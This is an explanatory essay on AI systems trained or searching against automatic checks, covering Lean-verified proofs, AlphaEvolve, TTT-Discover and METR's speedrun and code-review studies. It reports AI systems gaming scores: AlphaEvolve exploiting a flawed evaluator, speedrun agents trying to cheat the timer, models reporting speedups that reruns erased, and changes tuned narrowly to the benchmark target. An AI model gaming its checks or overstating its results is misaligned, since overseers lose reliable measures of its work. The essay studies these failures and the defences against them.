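When given an especially hard problem, AlphaProof ran the same training loop again on hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem. Gemini and a set of programs wrote the variants, which included simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. On a collection of past IMO problems without geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem. It solved 53.9% with 50 TPU-days of extra training per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days.

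At the 2024 IMO, people translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them after two to three days of extra training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn from exact checks that take little compute, because its success on problems outside the training set kept rising during the main run. But checkability does not explain all of its results. After the extra training, it solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, although the same kernel checked all three. The translator was also weaker in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its translations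 were correct, compared with 81.3% in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to learn from, but the paper does not test this explanation.

### When the GPU waits for the kernel

A Lean check uses little compute, but it can take much longer than writing the step it checks. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models to prove theorems and found that the GPU wrote a step in milliseconds, then sat idle for seconds while Lean's kernel checked it on ordinary processors. The GPU was therefore in use less than 10% of the time. For example, if writing a step takes 50 milliseconds and checking it takes two seconds, the GPU works only 2.4% of the time.

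Their remedy is to run many checkers for each GPU, so that the GPU can work on other proofs while some are being checked. They add that the problem depends on the workload. For example, a model that writes a whole proof before submitting it spends more time writing between checks. DeepMind's engineers also sped up checking by compiling common tactics into faster code, which made some tactics six times as fast.

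Checking each step also makes partial credit possible. Li and Shi rewarded a model whenever the kernel confirmed that fewer goals remained, so it could learn from differences in score even when every attempt failed. On a set of algebra theorems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when it was rewarded only for complete proofs. In software repair, they gave partial credit for the share of hidden tests passed, but this provided no signal because early attempts often passed none.

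### 722 manuscripts

By late 2026 AI systems had moved from competition problems to some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on October 26 the company announced a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about turning a needle in a small space. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

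OpenAI's October 6 release is better for comparing ways of checking, because some of its results came with Lean code and others only as written arguments. The release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean code.

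The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Lean would reject a step with a wrong sign, so complete and faithful Lean versions would have exposed the error before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

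Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because specialists had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without Lean code.

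Sutherland also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Since all the problems were mathematical, the failures would help test whether checkability predicts success and might show what else affects it. The successes alone provide less evidence about training than AlphaProof's results do, because OpenAI has not released the model.

### What a kernel costs and what a reader costs

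Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Xataka reports that one independent kernel checked it in 28 minutes using 80 processor threads. That is about 37 thread-hours, which would cost about $2 at an assumed five cents per thread-hour, excluding the work of preparing the files for the kernel. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 years of full-time work.

A fairer comparison is with a specialist reading an ordinary paper. If checking one of the 722 manuscripts takes a 40-hour week, it costs $2,400 at the $60 an hour assumed for expert readers in the earlier table. One person would need about 14 years to check the whole release. OpenAI said the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. On these assumptions, checking a written proof takes a reader far longer than finding it took the model, which is the reverse of the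 usual asymmetry.

Lean code restores the asymmetry by acting as a certificate, but somebody has to write it. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that translating a one-page textbook proof used to take days or even weeks in some cases, even when Lean already had all the necessary definitions. AI has made translation much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely without human help. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI said that its model needed 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to translate and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Translation and verification together thus took about a fifth as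 long as solving, and nearly all of the advantage over human readers depends on fast translation.

### Which statement did Lean check?

A kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0. The statement "(n − 5) + 5 = n for every n" looks true, but it is false for these numbers, because n = 3 gives 5 on the left side.

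Such errors are harder to spot in research mathematics. When someone claimed in January 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed the claim on a forum for Lean users. The claim relied on a formal version of the problem from a public collection. Skrivan thought this version was wrong and remembered it as mostly AI-generated. If he was right, checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the error was in the statement being proved.

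AlphaProof could be trained on bad translations because the problems were only practice, but someone who wants a particular theorem proved needs its statement translated correctly. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a one-line definition that someone else had already written in Mathlib, and a separate tool confirmed that his code proved exactly that line. Readers therefore had to inspect only that line and the definitions it used, because the kernel checked the 17 million lines of proof.

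Checking the statement does not settle whether it is the result that was announced. OpenAI said on October 26 its work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists mathematically. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem accepts this form only if the solver also proves further properties. If Woit is right, the Lean theorem is correct, but OpenAI's description of it was misleading.

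### Lean code and the paper beside it

Lean code may not confirm the paper published with it, though people often assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof.

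Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version uses five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

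This leaves the main theorem secure, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate from the paper relies on a claim that the code does not verify. In training, rewarding a model when Lean accepts its code does not reward it for writing an accurate explanation, so the explanation needs its own check, by a reader or by a model trained to grade written proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which they show is harder than deciding whether programs halt. This is a worst-case result, like those in the previous section, so a particular paper may still be easy to translate. An author can remove an ambiguity by answering questions about the unclear sentence.

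### Solving problems and understanding them

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement criticizing the company for publishing too quickly to write the proof up properly or cite earlier work, Infobae reports. Woit raised a broader objection in *Slopocalypse*, a post about the 722 manuscripts. Mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, he wrote, but this is only a proxy for new understanding, and OpenAI seemed to be exploiting that weakness to collect as much credit as it could. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harming the field. The Indian Express describes the lecture in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

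The proxy used to work because people could rarely solve a famous problem without developing ideas that others could use. Alpöge's proof weakens that connection. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the surrounding mathematics, and the proof is too long for anyone to read. Young mathematicians also build careers by solving open problems. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", leaving young mathematicians little time to adapt.

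Other mathematicians welcomed the results. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the release of the 722 manuscripts began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. For instance, researchers who had assumed that the exponential time hypothesis was true can now look for algorithms that it seemed to rule out.

A formal proof can also help people understand an argument. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a proof he still had doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it without fully understanding it, according to a 2026 presentation on Lean, and Scholze praised Lean as a guide through the proof's "thick jungle". There was a similar effort to understand Alpöge's proof. Within two days of its publication, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released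 a draft explaining its methods, unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

These examples suggest that understanding can come after a machine proof, which weakens the case against solving problems this way. They do not fully answer Woit's objection, because mathematicians chose to study those two proofs closely and may not do the same for hundreds of others. A kernel does not score the creation of new concepts or a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful, both of which Hubert and colleagues had already named as open challenges for AI.

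The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. On November 22, the day after the Lean community certified the proof, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

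## Constructions and algorithms scored by a program

Some mathematical results need no proof assistant, because the result is an object that anyone can measure. A tighter packing or a faster program beats the old record as soon as someone has measured it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system that Google DeepMind built for problems of this kind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a crude program that solves it badly, and an *evaluator*, a function that turns any solution into one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

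1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, favoring good ones, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes edits.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores the result.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score, so that later rounds can build on it.

In most of the mathematical work, the program that the language model edited was itself a search program. It had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

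### Eleven hexagons

Wei's example, fitting 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon, shows what an evaluator does. An arrangement amounts to 33 numbers: two for the position of each hexagon and one for its rotation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the score as

score = s + total area of overlap,

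where s is the side of the smallest outer hexagon that contains the whole arrangement. The evaluator finds s by binary search, adds up the overlaps among the 55 pairs of hexagons, and prefers lower totals. An arrangement that fits into a side of 3.90 but has overlaps of 0.05 scores 3.95, so it loses to a valid packing with a side of 3.931.

The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh any reduction in s that comes from overlapping. If a corner pokes 0.001 into a neighbor's side, the overlapping area is only about 0.0000017, which could be less than the reduction in s. Georgiev and colleagues describe their penalty as big and say they chose it so that no locally best arrangement contains overlaps.

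AlphaEvolve reduced the best known side length of the container from 3.943 to 3.931 for 11 hexagons, and from 4.000 to 3.942 for 12. Removing one hexagon from the new packing of 12 therefore also gives a packing of 11 that beats the old record.

The problem clearly has four of Wei's five properties. Everyone agrees that a smaller side is better, computers can score many arrangements at once, rounding is the only source of noise, and side lengths rank any two valid packings. The fifth property, speed, is less clear. Scoring one arrangement takes a fraction of a second, but scoring a search program means letting it run for its full time, far longer than Wei's "few seconds". This is practical for AlphaEvolve because it needs only thousands of language model outputs, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues consider even 100 hours of computation per candidate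 feasible.

A score of 3.931 from the evaluator proves that a packing of that size exists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Johann Schellhorn later refined AlphaEvolve's packings and pointed out that, surprisingly, they were not completely symmetric.

### Records and dead ends

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, though many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also works recursively on larger matrices, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needed 49. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known multiplication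 count in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two.

The same loop improved Google's own software. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and a faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, then tested 67 problems and reported the failures too. One success was placing 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had placed 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not managed it in months of attempts.

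On the Turán problem, which concerns how dense a network of three-way links can be without containing a certain pattern, AlphaEvolve typically reached the best known value of 5/9 in one round and never improved on it. It also found no counterexample to a conjecture by John Duchi about products of matrices. These results are weak evidence of AlphaEvolve's ability or inability, because mathematicians conjecture that 5/9 is optimal, and Duchi's conjecture may be true.

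Two other cases are more informative, because better answers were already known. In the first, the goal was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any d, the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after the team suggested a useful kind of structure. The second problem compares the number of sums and differences that a set of integers produces. AlphaEvolve reached a bound of about 1.21 within a few hours, while a published construction gives 1.2715. Both evaluators were exact and took little compute, so the difficulty was finding good candidates.

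### A score better than the best possible

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in evaluators. In one experiment, they asked it for 100 networks with as few triangles as possible for their number of connections. The evaluator plotted each network's density of triangles against its density of connections, joined the points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize.

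The true minimum is a curve made of arches, and a straight line between two points on an arch passes below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, which made its area smaller than the best possible one. The team noticed because the mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved where the curve lies. They replaced the straight lines with lines that cannot pass below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the right answer.

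On an open problem, there would have been no known optimum to expose the mistake. The team had similar trouble when an evaluator checked only selected points to confirm that a function was positive, because the function could be negative between them.

### Searching with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve uses scores to choose which programs appear in the next prompt, but it does not train its language model, so the next user's problem starts with the same model. Its results therefore show how useful a check that is easy to run is for search, but they are only indirect evidence for verifier's law, which is about training.

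This kind of search still depends on the model that makes the proposals. For an easy problem about functions, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem about sets in finite geometry, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. The loop itself is easy to copy, and *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

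### When the training problem is the test problem

Machine learning researchers normally keep training and test problems separate, because a model that has only memorized its training answers is useless on new problems. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that this concern doesn't apply when the goal is to solve one valuable open problem, a situation he writes as "train=test". For example, a system meant to pack 11 hexagons doesn't need to be able to do anything else.

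The argument holds only when the scored object is the whole result. Google's job-assignment rule had to work on future jobs, so the engineers tested it on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used. Georgiev and colleagues had the same issue with a problem about sums and products in finite number systems, where AlphaEvolve seemed to beat a known growth rate. They concluded that the gain came from the modest size of the examples and would vanish for very large ones.

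*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) extends Wei's idea by training a model on a single problem. The method, TTT-Discover, starts from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and makes 50 updates with 512 attempts each. A run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500. Many attempts start from an earlier solution, chosen by a rule that favors promising solutions but also selects ones that have rarely been used.

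The training also differs from ordinary GRPO because only the best solution matters. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. TTT-Discover weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how much the best attempt dominates, then divides by the average weight and subtracts one. With β = 2, the advantages are −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and +2.10 (leaving out a small term that keeps the model close to its original version). Training now encourages only the best attempt and discourages the other three, including the two with average scores.

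The table compares this method with the best earlier results and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The goal in the first three problems is to find functions that prove tighter mathematical bounds. The goal in the last two is to write fast GPU code, and the results are running times in microseconds.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Without training | TTT-Discover |
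|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode on an MI300X chip (lower is better) | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |

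TTT-Discover set records on three of these five problems. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second inequality, and its MLA-Decode code was no faster than the best human entry on any of three test machines (the table shows one). It matched but did not beat the best known results for packing circles in a square.

The most striking result is on TriMul, where the untrained model's best code was almost four times slower than the best human entry and the trained model's was 15% faster. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the untrained attempts all started from scratch while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions. On Erdős's problem, even the untrained model beat AlphaEvolve's record, so some of the progress there came from using a different model.

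The organizers of the TriMul competition reviewed the winning code and found that it followed much the same strategy as the best human entry but carried it out better. They also warned that storing some numbers at low precision, as the code did and the rules allowed, might cause errors in a full application, a use the score did not cover.

Training on one score can also make a model's attempts too similar. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal to encourage variety. On Erdős's problem and circle packing, the code it generated was more varied than TTT-Discover's at every stage the paper compares.

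### Quick to check, hard to stumble on

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It sends a point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

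- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Setting x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4 gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Setting x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2 makes xy equal to −3/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are again zero. The map sends both points to the same output, so it is not reversible. The remaining step is to expand the determinant and confirm that it equals −2 everywhere. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement.

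Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why brute force would probably never have found this map. For polynomials of degree seven, the determinant can have 1,329 terms besides the constant (Tao's post has 1,299, an arithmetic slip), and all of them must cancel. The map has three coordinates, each a polynomial in three variables with up to 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^360 maps to try, a number with 172 digits.

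The check also doesn't narrow the search. Tao's post describes a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. Starting from this idea would leave far fewer maps to search, but someone would first have to think of it. The check took little effort and settled the question within a day, but finding the map depended on what Fable and the mathematicians contributed.

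### Somebody has to write the score

Mathematicians had already stated exactly what would count as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover also need a score that shows which failed attempts are closest to success. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. The number of touching pairs would be a correct score, but small movements of the cylinders would rarely change it. The team instead measured how far each pair was from touching, and AlphaEvolve found an almost exact solution in two hours.

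The team using AlphaEvolve had more trouble with a conjecture that every network in which each point has at least three connections contains a loop whose length is a power of two (4, 8, 16 and so on). A counterexample would have no such loops, so the team penalized networks for each one. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample with up to 40 points. A network with one such loop may be no closer to a counterexample than a network with ten, in which case the score would misdirect the search.

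The time needed to set up a problem varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours, but their team included one of AlphaEvolve's developers, and they found that the system always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Many of the constraints became clear only after the experts had seen early results.

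Benchmark designers can do some of this work in advance. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects hard discovery problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers. This makes it easier to compare systems, but people still had to choose the problems and decide what would count as an answer. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

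## Machine-learning engineering, where scores are noisy or incomplete

Much of the engineering behind AI models can also be scored. An engineer who speeds up a training program can time it, and one who fixes a bug can run the project's tests. These scores are less dependable than the size of a hexagon packing. Two runs of the same training program take different times, and a bug fix can pass every test and still be code that nobody wants in the project.

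### A race that lasts 86 seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and timing ends when the model's prediction error on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They can change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of the ideas have spread beyond the contest, including Muon, a widely used method for updating a model's parameters.

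METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, used the speedrun to compare AI agents with people. It first estimated how much work people put into an improvement. Two prolific contributors said they had spent about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together saved 9.8%. From these interviews and a language model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true figure may well be higher, because the estimate leaves out the published research that some of the ideas came from.

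Six AI models then each had up to five days and $10,000 to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. They could time their programs as often as they liked, and their instructions were to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight. Afterwards METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had reported faster and faster times, but their final programs were no faster than the one they started with. The reruns confirmed gains for two newer models, about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

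An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same speedup. This was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, and people were better value at larger budgets. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% speedup by people cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

Later models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

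### Why a small gain takes so many runs to confirm

One contributor to the speedrun tried to reproduce a record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. With the contributor's improvements, the program took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, still slower than the official record. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, credited the contributor with the 0.52-second reduction. Comparing times from different machines would have hidden a real improvement.

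Times also vary on a single machine. Averaging n runs divides the random error by √n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The average of eight runs then has a standard error of 0.18%, which is small enough to tell a 1% gain from no gain if an agent tests only one change.

But agents test hundreds of changes (GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants) and keep the best, and the best score is often a lucky one. If 650 variants were all exactly as fast as the original and an agent timed each once, the fastest would typically look about 1.6% faster. With eight runs each, it would still look about 0.55% faster. Timing the winner again solves this problem, because the new runs played no part in choosing it. After 40 new runs, its average measured gain would be close to the true gain of zero, with a standard error of 0.08%.

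This makes checking expensive. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, one 86-second run on eight chips costs about 57 cents. The modest training run in the earlier example needed 512,000 checks, which cost $512 when a program only had to compare answers. If each check instead timed a speedrun program once, the total would be about $290,000. Timing it eight times per check would bring the total to about $2.3 million. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost, although the agents probably used their chips wastefully.

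Random errors in scores slow down reinforcement learning but don't push it toward bad work, because good and bad attempts are equally likely to score too high by chance. The risk is greater for methods that concentrate on the best score, such as AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover. They can end up building on solutions that scored well by chance, unless someone times the top solutions again.

### Faster by the clock

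Some of the agents' real gains were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were worth accepting, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5. The maintainer's favorite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying what took up time in each training step.

One of the rejected changes stopped updating a large part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target, 3.28. Another kept training past the planned end until the error reached the target. Both were tuned so closely to this target that they would be unlikely to help train a different model. Any time they saved still counted in full, because the benchmark measures only how long it takes to reach 3.28.

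In early versions of the task, the agents also tried to cheat. METR then moved the timer into a file the agents could not edit, did its own calculation of the error from the model's raw predictions, and checked that each model started untrained. These measures make the reported time trustworthy, but a change that improves the time may still not be useful elsewhere.

The time also doesn't show where an idea came from. In trial runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later human records. METR left these runs out of its main results because including them would have overstated what the agents could discover.

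### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software tests leave out even more. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewers examined 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready for the project to accept.

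All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one still got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the original work took, so the agent had done much of the work.

This was a small study, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score models' fixes for real software bugs. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 bugs without knowing which fixes came from AI. The five models that wrote them were released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

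The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these, so the human standard is noisy too. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that 34% approval became 50%. The adjusted approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Some rejections were about style, but in others the code broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

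The tests wrongly rejected few fixes. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found valid fixes for only one of the bugs.

If training on tests improves only what the tests measure, test scores should rise faster than approval rates. They rose about 10 points a year faster, but this is weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. And the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

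The study probably understates what agents can do in practice, because the agents it tested had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. Some of what the tests missed, such as formatting, would be easy to add to an automatic score, but a reader would still need to judge whether the documentation is clear.

### When most accepted answers are wrong

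A test that makes few mistakes can still accept mostly wrong answers if right answers are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and that the test accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. Among 10,000 attempts:

- 100 are correct, and the test accepts 95 of them.
- 9,900 are incorrect, and the test accepts 495 of them.
- 95 of the 590 accepted attempts are correct, or about 16%.

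If 20% of attempts were correct, the same test would accept 2,300 answers, of which 1,900 (83%) would be correct. The probability that an accepted answer is correct therefore depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the test.

More attempts don't solve the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let a be the share of attempts that are both correct and accepted, and s the share that are accepted. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

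(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

In the example, a is 0.0095 and s is 0.059. As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s, which is the same 16%.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect test | Success with the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.1% |

The two tests perform similarly for ten attempts, so a small trial could easily miss the difference.

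Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying again until an answer passed the check. A stronger model that is right 20% of the time on its first attempt would beat the model in the table, however many attempts the weaker model made. There is no such limit with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof.

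They tested the argument on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Programs that passed the original tests then had to pass much larger hidden sets of tests. In one problem, a program had to pick out the positive numbers from a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited tries, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

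Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Later work supports the limit but complicates the comparison between weak and strong models. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests rises with ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This may be because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. The finding is compatible with the earlier result because the two measure different things. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. If the tests accept all correct programs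 and pass wrong ones at Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's figure is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

Iyengar also showed that the limit can be useful for planning. His method measures a model's success rate and a verifier's errors on a small sample with known answers, then uses these to divide a budget between attempts and checks. On new problems, this division gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight.

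### What training does with a flawed test

Extra attempts don't change the share of wrong programs that a test accepts, but training can raise it. In the example above, training would reward about five wrong programs for every correct one. If each wrong program passes for a different accidental reason, rewarding it teaches the model little that applies to other problems. But if many pass for the same reason, such as treating the inputs that tests usually contain as special cases, the model learns to write more programs like them. The test may then accept far more than 5% of the model's wrong programs.

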